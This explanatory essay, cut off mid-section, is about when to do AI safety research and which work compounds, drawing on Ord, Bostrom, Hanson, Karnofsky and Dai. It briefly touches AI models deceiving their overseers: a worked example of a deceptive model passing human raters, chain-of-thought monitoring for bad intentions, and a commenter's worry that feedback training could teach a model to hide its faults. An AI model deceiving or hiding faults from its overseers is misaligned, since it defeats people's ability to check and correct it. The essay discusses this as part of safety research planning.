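# Choosing AI safety research whose benefits compound over time

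## What does it mean for safety research to compound?

AI safety research is scientific and technical work on making artificial intelligence systems trustworthy, rather than more capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) divides it into four areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe harms are. Development covers stating how a system should behave, building it, and checking before release that it behaves that way. Control means monitoring a system after release and stepping in when it goes wrong. Societal resilience prepares the rest of the world for failures and misuse. Much of the research concerns alignment, which means giving AI systems the behaviour, goals and values their makers intend.

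Researchers and funders can't do everything at once, so they have to choose an order, and for some kinds of research the order matters a great deal. Safety research compounds when starting it earlier makes its contribution larger by the time advanced AI arrives, because later researchers build on it or change direction in response. A simple example is training a researcher who goes on to train others.

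### Why the work has a deadline

The definition refers to a moment of arrival because many people in the field expect a point after which further safety work will matter much less. They usually describe this point as the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation as a whole. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, suggests markers such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold for planning purposes, because people want their plans to produce results before it, and plans that mature afterwards are likely to be heavily disrupted. Wiblin (2026) reports in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from a few months later, that Ord also treats the threshold as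 the deadline for solving alignment.

A separate reason is that AI systems may come to do most of the research, which would make a month of human work a tiny share of the total. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, discussed this with Rob Wiblin in October 2025. She thought the gap between automating AI research and having AI that nobody can control might be a year or less. People in the field call this last stretch "crunch time". According to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, one sometimes hears that most relevant safety work will happen then and that present work is marginal. The post expresses suspicion of this claim but accepts that the reasoning has some logic.

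There may also be more than one deadline. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for preparing for a wider range of challenges than alignment alone. It rejects what it describes as a common view, that everything depends on alignment because people will either fail at it and lose control for good, or succeed and use aligned AI to solve the remaining problems. If the paper is right, different pieces of research may have different deadlines, some of which may fall well before or after the others.

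### Timelines, marginal value and diminishing returns

A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to different arrival dates for transformative AI, though people often quote only the median. Ord's median is 2038, so he thinks transformative AI is as likely to arrive before that year as after it. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. A ten-year project would therefore finish too late to be useful in some of the futures he takes seriously, and decades early in others.

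The marginal value of research is the benefit of doing a little more of it, given the work that other people will do anyway. It can be small even when the subject is vital. If five hundred people are already going to study a question, one more may add little.

Marginal value usually falls as work accumulates, and economists call this diminishing returns. Researchers tend to take the questions that promise most for the least effort, and whoever comes later works on what remains. A common simplification makes total value grow with the logarithm of total work:

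value = k × ln(W)

Here W is the amount of work and k is a constant that reflects the importance of the problem. One more unit of work is worth about k/W, so an extra year is worth roughly ten times as much after 10 researcher-years as after 100.

### Ord's scheme of 2014

The usual starting point for thinking about early and late work is Ord's July 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which gives one reason to wait and four reasons to start early. The essay covers all labour on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-run potential, and uses AI as its main example.

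The reason to wait is that it is harder to see what will help against a distant risk than against a near one. Ord calls this nearsightedness. He imagined someone who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer, then learns that another risk was larger or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord does not blame her for failing to foresee this, but he does fault her for exposing herself needlessly to bad luck, since she could have worked later, with a better idea of what mattered most.

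Ord contrasted this with course setting, which is work that changes what other people do later. If a community is heading the wrong way, an early correction saves more wasted effort than a late one. Self-improvement is a gain in a person's or organisation's abilities that lasts with little upkeep, such as a degree or a better-run office. Growth increases the labour available later, for example by recruiting people or investing money. Serial depth is the number of stages in a piece of work that must be done one after another, like the floors of a skyscraper. A problem with many such stages needs an early start, because adding people at the end cannot make up for missing years. Ord was least certain of serial depth, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

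Self-improvement and growth overlap. Ord observed that growth which soon reaches a ceiling behaves like self-improvement. For example, an organisation that could raise $10,000 a year becomes able to raise $1,000,000 a year and stays at that level. Self-improvement and growth both leave later researchers with more people, money, skill or better tools, so "growth work" in this report means either one.

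Ord concluded that early years suit course setting and growth work, while later years suit object-level research, which tries to solve a safety problem itself, provided that people leave enough time for its stages. He thought object-level research at the time of writing could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research later, and that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. These figures are his judgements, not the results of a model, and he ended by asking for quantitative work on the question.

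He also tied his advice to the forecasts available then. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among respondents from the hundred leading AI researchers it was 2050. That left roughly 25 to 35 years, and he proposed more attention to course setting and growth over the following decade, with an emphasis on object-level work after that. That decade ended in 2024. With his present median of 2038, about twelve years remain. The same considerations still apply, but how much weight each deserves depends on the dates. A nearer risk is easier to see, so the case for waiting weakens, and growth work has fewer years to make up for the effort put into it.

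### What compounding is not

Three other good qualities of research are easy to confuse with compounding. Research can be urgent, durable or important without compounding at all.

Safety work can be urgent without having benefits that compound. Suppose engineers find, a week before release, that a particular phrasing makes a model give out dangerous instructions. They need to fix the fault that week, and the fix may prevent real harm. But if it only filters that phrasing in that model, it stops being useful when the company retires the model, and it doesn't help people working on the next one.

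Durable work keeps its value. A correct mathematical proof about a safety property will still be correct in fifty years. But if no other researcher ever uses it, it will be worth the same on the day AI arrives whether its author finished it in 2027 or in 2032, because nothing that happened in the extra five years depended on it.

Important work may have the same large effect whenever it is finished, as long as it is finished before the deadline. For example, a tested plan for cutting off a data centre that attackers have taken over could be enormously valuable on the one day somebody needs it. But having the plan ready five years before that day helps no more than having it ready one month before, unless the emergency comes sooner than expected.

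A training course whose graduates teach others is different from all of these. If each graduate trains one more person every two years, one graduate ten years before AI arrives leads to 32 trained people by that date, while one graduate two years before leads to 2. This growth can happen even if the course isn't urgent and any single lesson in it is trivial.

The training course compounds much like interest does, since its graduates produce more graduates. The comparison is looser for much other research. A result that moves 20 people off a dead end saves 200 researcher-years if ten years remain and 40 if two remain. That benefit grows linearly with the time left, not exponentially, but it still counts as compounding here because its size depends on what later researchers do.

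Being early in an empty field is not enough either. In 2014, a reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Ord's Global Priorities Project essay argued roughly that work in a young field is worth more because the easy problems are still there, so someone who works before the crowd does a larger fraction of the total. Another reader replied that whoever takes an easy problem leaves one fewer for others, whose work then achieves less, so the effects should cancel.

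The reply is right if research has only diminishing returns. If researchers will do 100 years of work before AI arrives, an extra year brings the total to 101 whether it comes at the beginning or the end. The same reader named an exception. If the amount of future work depends on the amount already done, early progress moves the whole field forward. This is compounding, though the reader doubted that it happens in AI safety.

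The date of the work can also matter without compounding, because AI may arrive before the crowd does. If AI comes when the field has done only 10 years of work, an extra early year raises the total to 11, which on the logarithmic formula is worth nearly ten times as much as going from 100 to 101. Anyone who had put off their year of work would never get to do it. Ord argues that safety and governance work deserves an extra multiplier now because it is more neglected than it will be later. On the reasoning above, the multiplier applies if AI comes early, but an early start adds nothing by itself if AI comes late and the crowd has time to form.

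Real projects often mix these qualities. Engineers who fix one fault may discover its general cause, and everyone who later builds a model can then use their method. Ord allowed for this in 2014, accepting that some early object-level research would be needed to find out whether a risk is credible, to win academic respect for the subject, and to keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive. He counted the benefit in each case as course setting or growth. Commenters on the Global Priorities Project essay gave more weight to the direct value of such research. They argued that people learn things from hands-on work that they cannot learn from planning, and that somebody eventually has to solve the problems themselves. Both positions allow early object-level research, but they differ on whether it must also help later work to be justified.

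### Two meanings of "value that grows as advanced AI approaches"

People sometimes describe the best early research as work whose value grows as advanced AI approaches. That phrase has two meanings, which imply opposite conclusions about when to do the work.

Compounding can describe how the contribution of a single piece of work grows over time. A training course from 2026 has produced a few researchers by 2028 and many by 2036, so its total contribution rises every year until AI arrives. As with retirement savings, this growth is a reason to begin early.

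The value of safety research can also depend on when people do it. A month spent testing how an AI system might deceive its overseers may be worth more in 2036 than in 2026, because by then researchers can test a system close to the dangerous one. In that case, it is better to save the month for later.

Let V(t) be the amount that one month of work at date t contributes by the date of arrival. For compounding research, V(t) falls as t approaches arrival, because later work has less time to spread. Where nearsightedness dominates, V(t) rises. You could draw a line that rises over the years for both the training course and the deception tests, but the course's line would follow a single project, while the tests' line would join separate projects begun in different years. A funder who heard that training "grows in value as AI approaches" might think, as is true of the tests, that starting later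 makes it more valuable, and so delay the course until it had almost no time to train anyone.

Both effects are real, and the literature often lists them together. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short EA Forum reference entry, gives short-sightedness as a reason to focus on near-term risks and building capacity as a reason to work now on distant ones. The effects can even support each other when they apply to different work. The 2021 post *How do we prepare for final crunch time* starts from the possibility that most alignment research will happen in the last few years before the deadline. The more valuable those years are, the more it matters that researchers working then have good tools, sound training and a clear idea of the problem. Other people can start providing these long beforehand, but the value of this preparation depends on correctly guessing, years ahead, what those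 researchers will need.

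## When is it better to wait?

It is better to wait when a researcher who starts later would know so much more, or have such better tools, that the gain outweighs the lost time. The usual argument for waiting is Ord's argument from nearsightedness. He doesn't set it out in steps, but it depends on four claims:

1. The further off a threat is, the less people know about its form, its likelihood and what would help against it.
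2. Work on a specific solution keeps its value only if it fits the threat that eventually arrives.
3. People will learn more as the threat comes closer, even if this researcher doesn't start now.
4. The researcher can save the effort for later without losing it.

If all four are true and nothing else differs, an hour of work is worth more the later it is done. Ord's critics have mostly questioned whether people learn without doing the work, and whether effort saved now will still be available later.

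### Four ways to lose early work

Ord mentions four possible problems with starting a project early. The project can turn out to have addressed the wrong risk, for example if engineered diseases prove more dangerous than AI. It can address the wrong part of the right risk, as when a researcher makes one kind of AI system safer but regulation turns out to have mattered more. Other people might have done the work anyway, perhaps because AI companies needed the same result for their products. Or the work might have taken far less effort later, with tools that didn't exist yet.

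The survey behind Ord's forecasts illustrates how hard it was to see ahead. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They counted 170 responses to 549 invitations (Ord says 174). The median dates were far apart, at 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance, and 2075 for a 90% chance. Leading researchers gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance, but only 29 of them replied.

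Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most, and let people choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%. About 40% chose artificial neural networks, 36% large datasets and 21% systems based on logic. Almost a third chose methods not yet known. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on very large datasets, so most respondents did not pick the approach that came to dominate. A safety researcher who asked these experts what kind of system to make safe would have received no clear answer.

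### Where a figure of one-tenth could come from

Ord guessed that early object-level research might keep less than a tenth of its value. He gave no calculation, but multiplying the discounts for several moderate doubts can produce a fraction this small.

Take an invented project that is useful only if it meets four conditions. It must address the right risk, take the right approach, produce something that others would not have produced, and cost about as little as it would cost later. Suppose that each condition is 60% likely to hold and that the four are independent:

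0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

The project has 13% of the expected value it would have if all four conditions were certain, even though each condition is more likely than not to hold.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the conditions always held or failed together, 60% of the value would remain. If better tools would only have halved the cost, the project would keep half its value when that condition failed, and the total would rise to 17%. Later research can also go wrong. If each condition is 90% likely to hold for someone who starts later, that person's work keeps 66% of its value, and the early project is worth about a fifth as much. For the early project to be worth only a tenth as much, each condition would have to be about 50% likely to hold for the early researcher. That is pessimistic, but it was reasonable for someone who expected human-level AI in 26 years and didn't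 know which methods would produce it.

### Bostrom on what a discovery is worth

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the survey, reached a related conclusion in the last chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". He argued that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information earlier, which can be much less than the value of the information itself. Suppose a theorem brings 5 units of benefit a year, and someone else would have proved it three years later. However deep the theorem is, the first proof is worth 15 units, the benefit from those three years.

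Getting an answer slightly sooner can matter greatly if people use it at once. Bostrom accepted that building more theory on the answer counts as using it, but only if that theory is itself important and urgent. Many questions in pure mathematics and philosophy don't meet this condition. He inferred that people could leave some of them to more capable successors, whether enhanced humans or machines, and focus for now on making sure such successors will exist. In a footnote, he limited this advice to some of the best minds and said he was not asking everyone to leave pure mathematics.

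Bostrom used this argument for delaying metaphysics to support work on AI safety. *Superintelligence 29*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises the advice as choosing time-sensitive problems over timeless ones. The same reasoning also applies when choosing between safety projects. Suppose that in 2038 engineers will need a method for detecting hidden goals in an AI system. One group finds it in 2028, and nobody uses it or builds on it before 2038. The group has added nothing if another group would have found the method in 2033, but has added the method's entire value if the other group would have taken until 2040. An early result is worth having if others would have been too late, or if people use it or build on it before it is needed.

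Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, defended Bostrom's view but found a puzzle in it. Two groups of mathematicians announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose a proof would have taken another ten years if neither group had worked on it. By Bostrom's measure, each group's proof is worth nothing, because the other group's proof would have arrived that day anyway. Yet together the two groups brought the result forward by ten years. The puzzle matters more for assigning credit afterwards than for deciding what to work on, because neither group could have known in advance that the other would finish that day, and each had a real chance of being the only one to succeed.

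A reader of Häggström's post questioned whether anyone can tell in advance how long a result can safely wait. Google's early search engine used the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices that was then roughly a century old. The reader argued that the theorem could have come fifty years later without harm, but not two hundred, and that nobody could have known this when it was proved. Häggström agreed that such judgements are extremely hard, but replied that researchers choose between problems all the time and have to do it as well as they can. The judgements are less difficult in AI safety than in pure mathematics, because people know roughly what the results are for.

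### Waiting for the problem to appear

The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader case for delay. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that people should usually wait until a problem has appeared in substantial form, and that saving resources until then leaves more to work with. He allowed for exceptions, but thought that anyone who wants to start early has to show that AI is one. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes his comparison with people in 1500, who could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. Hanson thinks control efforts work best when they draw on experience with systems already in use.

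Hanson's argument for waiting depends on AI improving gradually enough for people to gain experience with it in time. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he asked why early work on control would be especially valuable if AI progress isn't unusually "lumpy", that is, concentrated in a few large jumps. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* disagrees with him mainly on this point, and takes seriously the possibility that software could very quickly move beyond human control. In that case, the systems people most need experience with would appear too late to learn from.

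Gradual progress also helps only if somebody notices when to begin. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. A participant in the *Superintelligence 29* discussion found this somewhat reasonable for technical work, but argued that overcrowding on Mars would be obvious, whereas the moment when technical safety work becomes feasible might not be, and might come too late for the work to help. The participant suggested that researchers who prefer to wait should name a trigger in advance, such as an AI system passing a particular test or experts judging that human-level AI is a certain number of years away. A trigger would make it easier to distinguish a plan to start later from a decision never to start.

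### Learning by doing

Soon after Ord's essay appeared, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy gave several reasons to do at least some direct work early. The most important was that people learn from hands-on work. The commenter compared this to agile software development, in which programmers try something small, see how it works and then decide what to build next, instead of following a grand plan.

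The argument for waiting assumes that knowledge improves as the threat approaches, and this assumption is open to a serious objection. Some knowledge does improve without any help from safety researchers, such as knowledge of which AI methods work best. But nobody discovers that a proposed safety method fails until somebody tries it. If everyone waits, they may know little more about such methods later than they do now.

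The commenter also thought that a movement needs something to form around, and that interesting research draws people who want to do it rather than just talk about it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly argues that direct work today to prepare for AI arriving early builds a community of researchers who could move on to other problems if it arrives later.

Finally, people who put off work may never do it, because their group disbands, they lose interest or they find other things to do. A group with a 5% chance of dissolving each year has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. Waiting ten years would still be the better choice if it made the group's work ten times as valuable, since the expected value would be about six times that of working now. It would be a mistake if it made the work only one and a half times as valuable, since the expected value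 would then be about 0.9 times that of working now. The risk of dissolving therefore weakens Ord's argument only slightly if his one-tenth figure is right, but a lot if the advantage of waiting is modest.

People also differ in what they can usefully do while they wait. The same commenter advised an excellent AI researcher to do AI research and leave movement building to people who are excellent at that. A gifted engineer who spends ten years as a mediocre recruiter can't later recover the engineering work they could have done in that time.

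### Does Ord's concession weaken his conclusion?

Ord accepted that some object-level research is worth doing early for its effects on direction and growth, and said that this did not change his overall view. He is right about the reasons for early work, but they don't settle how much object-level research people should do early. His own figures suggest that it could be a large amount.

Ord guesses that a year of early object-level research is worth 0.1 years of later object-level research, while a year of early work on growth or direction is worth 10. An early project might spend nine-tenths of its effort only on solving the problem and the remaining tenth on showing other researchers which direction to take. The first part would be worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 years and the second 0.1 × 10 = 1 year, so the project would be worth slightly more than a full year of later research, even though nearly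 all the work on the solution itself would be wasted.

On the same figures, a year spent entirely on direction would be worth ten units, so Ord can still recommend that instead. His reply works if people can find the right direction by analysis alone. If they need experiments to find it, as the commenter believed, the mixed project is the best option available. The concession therefore weakens Ord's advice to postpone most object-level work more than it weakens his explanation of why early work matters.

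The concession could also become too broad, since almost any researcher can claim that a project will teach something. A reasonable test is to ask what others would do differently after each possible result. If a team spends six months finding out whether a safety method works on small models, and will abandon the method if it fails, the experiment passes this test. Spending the next four years perfecting the method for a kind of AI system that may never exist would fail it.

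### What has changed since 2014

In 2014 no AI system could hold a long conversation or write a working program from a description. Researchers can now experiment on systems that do both and that may resemble the ones they worry about. Where present systems show the problem, the argument for waiting is weaker. If a researcher's chance of being right on each of the four conditions rises from 60% to 85%, the share of value that survives rises from 13% to 52%.

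However, the improvement is uneven. Being close to the threat helps people choose the right risk and the right approach, but others are now more likely to do the same work because AI companies run their own safety teams. The prospect of cheaper tools has also become a stronger reason to delay engineering-heavy projects, because AI systems can now write much of the code.

Nearsightedness also remains a problem for work that depends on a particular model design. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. Wiblin reports that Ord considers this an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage. A researcher planning in 2014 could hardly have prepared for it. It may also disappear. Ord worries about research that would make models more capable but their reasoning unreadable, and thinks it could be among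 the most harmful research ever conducted. If companies adopted its methods, tools that read the chain of thought would lose most of their use. Such tools can still be worth building for today's models, but someone who wants one for the models of the 2030s would do better to wait until the design of those models is known.

*Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on priorities in AI strategy, applies Ord's idea of nearsightedness to current research. It recommends postponing questions about the later stages of AI development unless there is a positive reason to answer them now. For example, designing a legal system for living alongside superintelligent AI can wait, partly because AI could help with it later. The essay gives higher priority to understanding how current systems reason and behave, and describes the benefits of earlier understanding in this area as compounding.

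The essay advises spending a little effort on a rough first answer even to questions that seem safe to postpone, since that judgement may be wrong. For instance, a few weeks of work on the legal question might show that governments will soon set precedents that are hard to reverse, and that part of the question therefore can't wait.

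## What makes research guide later choices?

Spending a few weeks finding out which questions can wait may do more good than spending those weeks answering one of them. This is course setting, because it changes the work others do later or the decisions they make. Ord includes both working out the better direction and getting people to switch to it. His example was a community that develops specialists in one particular risk when it should develop people who could work on several.

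Course-setting research loses value with delay because it can redirect only future work. The size of the loss depends on when the work is done. If a field stays the same size for a decade, a two-year delay at the start misses a fifth of the decade's work. If the field doubles every two years, the same delay misses only about 3%, because nearly all the work comes later. The loss is larger if newcomers train in the wrong speciality and then find it hard to leave.

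### The value of information

Value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before taking it. A study is worth doing if this exceeds its cost:

net value = expected value of the best choice after learning − expected value of the best choice now − cost

The first term is an average over the study's possible results, since nobody knows the result when deciding whether to fund the study.

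Health economists developed this method to help choose between medical studies. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) work through a choice between three treatments in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*. On current evidence treatment Y is best, with an expected 13 units of health per patient, but another treatment would do better in three of five equally likely scenarios. If doctors could learn the true scenario before choosing, the expected benefit would rise to 15. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth only 2 units per patient, despite a 60% chance that Y is the wrong choice. For 100 patients a year over five years, that comes to 943 units after discounting, or about $47 million at the example's price per unit of health. Research on the question isn't worth doing if it would cost more than that.

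### A funder with two approaches

A hypothetical funder will spend 100 units a year for five years on safety research. She can back approach A or approach B. Only one will work, and there is a 60% chance that it is A. Without more information, she should back A and can expect 300 of her 500 units to be useful.

A study that uses 20 units and is always correct would leave her 480 units, all of which would go to the right approach. If she runs it at the start, she gains 180 useful units over the 300 she could expect without it. If she waits three years, she will already have spent 300 units on A, of which she can expect 180 to be useful. The study would then leave her another 180, all useful, for a total of 360, so the gain drops to 60. Each year of delay reduces the gain by 40 units, and in the last six months the study would use more units than it saves.

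Accuracy matters too. A study done at the start that is right 80% of the time makes 0.8 × 480 = 384 units useful, a gain of 84. One that is right 60% of the time loses 12, because it uses up 20 units that would have been 60% useful and never changes her choice. If its result is A, she backs A as she would have anyway, and if its result is B, this exactly cancels her earlier leaning towards A, so the two are equally likely and she has no reason to switch.

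Course setting loses value with delay if its accuracy stays the same, but it can be worth postponing if a later study would be more accurate. Suppose the funder could replace the 80% study in a year with one that is right 95% of the time. Waiting would raise the gain from 84 to 121, even though she would spend the first year on what may be the wrong approach. She should wait if the delay would raise accuracy above about 85%. Nearsightedness is a problem for research about direction as well as for research on solutions.

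### Six criteria

The formula implies that research must meet six conditions to guide later choices. The perfect study at the beginning of the five years gains 180 units. Each row of the table changes one fact about that study so that it fails only one condition.

| Criterion | What is different | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A decision is still open | The funder has already committed everything except the study's cost to A | −12 |
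| A possible result would change it | The study is right only 60% of the time | −12 |
| The result arrives in time | The study takes five years, and she funds A meanwhile | −12 |
| Someone with power over the decision would act on it | The funder will back A whatever the result | −12 |
| Much later effort depends on it | Her budget is 8 units a year, not 100 | −4 |
| People would not learn it soon anyway | Another group will publish the answer free after three months | −10 |

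How people handle a decision early on can determine whether it stays open. A health system that adopts a medical treatment may have to pay for equipment or buildings, and it can't recover that money if the treatment disappoints. Fenwick and colleagues describe a health system paying for such a treatment only for patients in a study until the results come in, while other patients go without it. A safety funder could keep decisions open by giving one-year grants, though researchers on short grants may avoid slow problems.

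Uncertainty justifies research only if resolving it could change the choice. *Cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis of NephroCheck and NGAL tests* estimated the value of resolving different uncertainties about diagnosing acute kidney injury. For the baseline probabilities, the value was £19.29 million. For patients' quality-of-life scores, it was zero, because no plausible scores would have changed which option was best.

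While a study runs, people use up some of the effort it was supposed to guide. Earlier calculations of a trial's value left out the patients who took part in it. In 2008, Eckermann and Willan argued in *Time and Expected Value of Sample Information Wait for No Patient* that analysts should also leave out patients treated elsewhere while the trial runs. This lowers the calculated value of trials and favours smaller ones.

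Many calculations of a study's value assume that everyone will follow the evidence. *Optimal clinical trial design using value of information methods with imperfect implementation* (2010) dropped this assumption in two examples and found that doing so greatly changed the best trial size and the expected gain from the trial. If the funder has an even chance of acting on a perfect study, that study is worth 84 units to her, the same as an 80% accurate study that she is sure to follow.

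In real estimates, the value of research depends heavily on how much later effort it can guide. *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss* put the maximum value of a further trial at £37 million to £170 million. Counting only two years of future patients reduced that maximum to between £8 million and £36 million.

More later effort also justifies more study of priorities, but not in proportion. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, consider a population of 100 patients, an existing treatment that works half the time, and a new one whose success rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%. The best trial includes nine patients, and the best size grows roughly with the square root of the population, so a population a hundred times larger needs a trial only about ten times larger.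 If research priorities work similarly, a growing field should put more total effort into choosing its direction, but a smaller share of its effort. *N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* points out that a trial that includes every patient leaves nobody to benefit from the result. Similarly, if everyone in a field studied priorities, nobody would be left to do the research they recommended.

Bostrom measures the value of a discovery by the benefit of having the information earlier than we otherwise would, and the last criterion applies this measure to a decision. The funder's study is worth doing only if the answer would otherwise have taken more than six months to reach her.

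### Karnofsky's list of questions

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, listed research questions that he thought would help people use money and talent better, even if the answer was only a well-argued best guess. One was how hard alignment will be. If it is very hard, he thought, funders could pay for persuasion and coordination to make developers cautious. If it isn't, they could help the countries, companies and people most likely to make wise decisions get ahead. These policies can work against each other, because helping one developer get ahead may intensify a race.

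Another question is which experimental results would show how hard alignment is. Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't easily describe even an imaginary result that would make him confident an AI system was safe. He suggested starting with a bad answer and improving it. In his deliberately naive example, researchers train a language model until people who glance at its answers rate them helpful, honest and harmless. They then check whether people who take more time agree. The next step is to list everything wrong with this test, design a better one and repeat.

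A deceptive model might fool the careful raters too. Suppose a funder thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or deceptive, and expects 95% of honest models and 90% of deceptive ones to pass. A pass would raise her confidence that the model is honest only from 50% to 51%, which is unlikely to change what she funds. If only 20% of deceptive models would pass, her confidence would rise to 83%. The hard part of answering Karnofsky's question is finding a test that most honest models would pass and most deceptive ones would fail.

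The question does better on the other criteria. Funders, including one that Karnofsky helped run, still had large sums to allocate. He expected the difficulty of alignment to become clearer as research and AI advanced, but thought it could stay ambiguous for a long time. He knew of fewer than ten people who focused on the question about experiments or seemed likely to produce noticeable insights into it soon. For experiments that nobody could run yet, he proposed paying for good forecasts of the results, which might provide some of the information early.

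He also asked which alignment result would deserve a $1 billion prize. Such a prize would deliberately draw researchers away from their existing work, so he thought it would be unfortunate to discover a better target soon after announcing it. A mistaken guide can be worse than none. If the funder in the example fully trusts a study that is no better than a coin toss, she ends up with 240 useful units instead of 300.

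*Some questions that I have about AI and the overall strategic situation* similarly gives a reason for wanting each answer. One question is whether automating AI research might fail to produce vastly superhuman AI within two years. This matters because a rapid transition would constrain both technical work and policy. Such reasons are a good start, but a funder would still need to know which grant she would make or refuse depending on the answer.

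### Problems that decision-makers cannot recognise

How soon people would learn something anyway depends partly on how easily they can recognise the problem. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, sorted problems this way in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* in November 2025. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which makes them unlikely to release an AI system while it appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so these decision-makers may well release the system without solving it.

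On this view, companies have a strong reason to solve legible problems before release, so outside research on them often finds what others would have found anyway. Dai also argues that work on highly legible problems may do net harm, because it brings the release date forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then delay release until somebody has a solution.

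In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai listed problems he had tried to make legible, including whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy and whether the power that AI gives people will corrupt their values. He felt some hopelessness about making every such problem legible to the people who matter. He suggested that it might do more good to convince decision-makers that important problems they can't see probably exist. A leader who believed this would not release a system just because all the known problems had been solved.

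The claim of net harm is the weaker part of Dai's argument, because it assumes that leaders wait to release a system until they have solved the problems they understand. Competition may push them to release it before then. In that case, solving a legible problem hardly changes the release date and may prevent damage. Making a problem legible is still far from solving it.

Work on legible problems can also be a step towards solving illegible ones. Dai attributes this reply to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models to give answers people rate highly. Using this method on current models may build knowledge and skills that researchers will need to align much more capable ones. Dai responds by asking whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. One commenter on *Legible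 vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* thought progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse, and gave the same training method as the main example. This could happen if a model learned to hide its faults from the people rating it.

Dai's distinction also shows that two of the criteria conflict. Other people are least likely to solve a problem that nobody recognises, but nobody will act on research about it either. The best targets are problems that decision-makers overlook now but would take seriously after a clear demonstration. Another commenter found this idea in a 2023 talk by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris imagines a company close to deploying transformative AI that handles alignment as sensibly as it can, with less careful rivals not far behind. He then asks what technical research he could do now to improve the company's plan.

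A project can stop meeting the criteria because it succeeded, since others are more likely to work on a problem once decision-makers recognise it. Dai advises organisations to change direction at that point instead of continuing out of inertia.

### Does anyone act on strategy research?

Even if all six criteria are right, research about priorities may rarely change what anyone does. There is some evidence for this in medicine. Stallard and colleagues report that statisticians have proposed for about fifty years that the size of a trial should depend on the number of future patients, but trial designers have very rarely followed this advice. Fenwick and colleagues say that value-of-information analysis still has limited influence on real decisions, partly because people find it complex and think it misses important uncertainties. Researchers in Britain and the United States have run pilot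 projects to see whether it can help set research priorities. AI strategy has no measure of benefit comparable to medicine's, so its calculations will probably not be more persuasive.

People make similar complaints about AI safety. In an exchange with Dai, one participant saw little demand in the field for philosophical work, and thought people probably wouldn't use it in deployment decisions unless the author also worked hard to meet and convince the right people. In another discussion, *Why do you think this work has less value*, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative told Dai that the job required some legible research that a good number of people found useful. Researchers who need an audience have a reason to avoid problems that nobody recognises yet.

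Karnofsky's essay also contains counterexamples. Nate Soares gave up a ten-year effort to reform the structure of government and began donating to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, where he later became a researcher. Karnofsky found this striking because it was so unusual. He also cited a report that estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computing power used in AI with that of biological brains. Many of the points it handled badly became the subject of later reports and debates. Ord described his 2014 essay as itself an example of course setting, and it has given later writers on priorities a vocabulary and a set of arguments.

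These cases show that such research can change careers and the questions other researchers study. They don't show that it led a company to delay a release or a funder to move money, or that the changes were improvements. Dai is similarly cautious about his own influence. He says some of the problems he wrote about have become more legible, perhaps partly because of his efforts, while others remain largely illegible to many important groups.

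A cheap study can be worth funding even if it has only a small chance of influencing how a large budget is spent. The funder's perfect study at the start repays its cost if she has more than about a 6% chance of acting on it. If the study is right 80% of the time, that chance must be above 12.5% when the study costs 20 units, and above 75% when it costs 100. The objection is therefore much stronger against long, expensive strategy projects than against short ones.

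Researchers can also increase the chance that a study influences the funder. Raising it from 25% to 75% would make the perfect study worth 96 units more, nearly five times what the study costs. It can therefore be worth asking the funder, before the study begins, which results would change her mind.

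## When must research be done in sequence over many years?

A funder who discovers the right direction can redirect her money within months, but the research itself may take much longer. If it has many steps that must be done one after another, like building the floors of Ord's skyscraper, extra money may not speed it up.

The number of stages doesn't by itself show how early the work must begin, because a stage can be short or long. If several chains of stages can run side by side, the longest one sets the minimum:

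minimum time = sum of the lengths of the stages in the slowest chain

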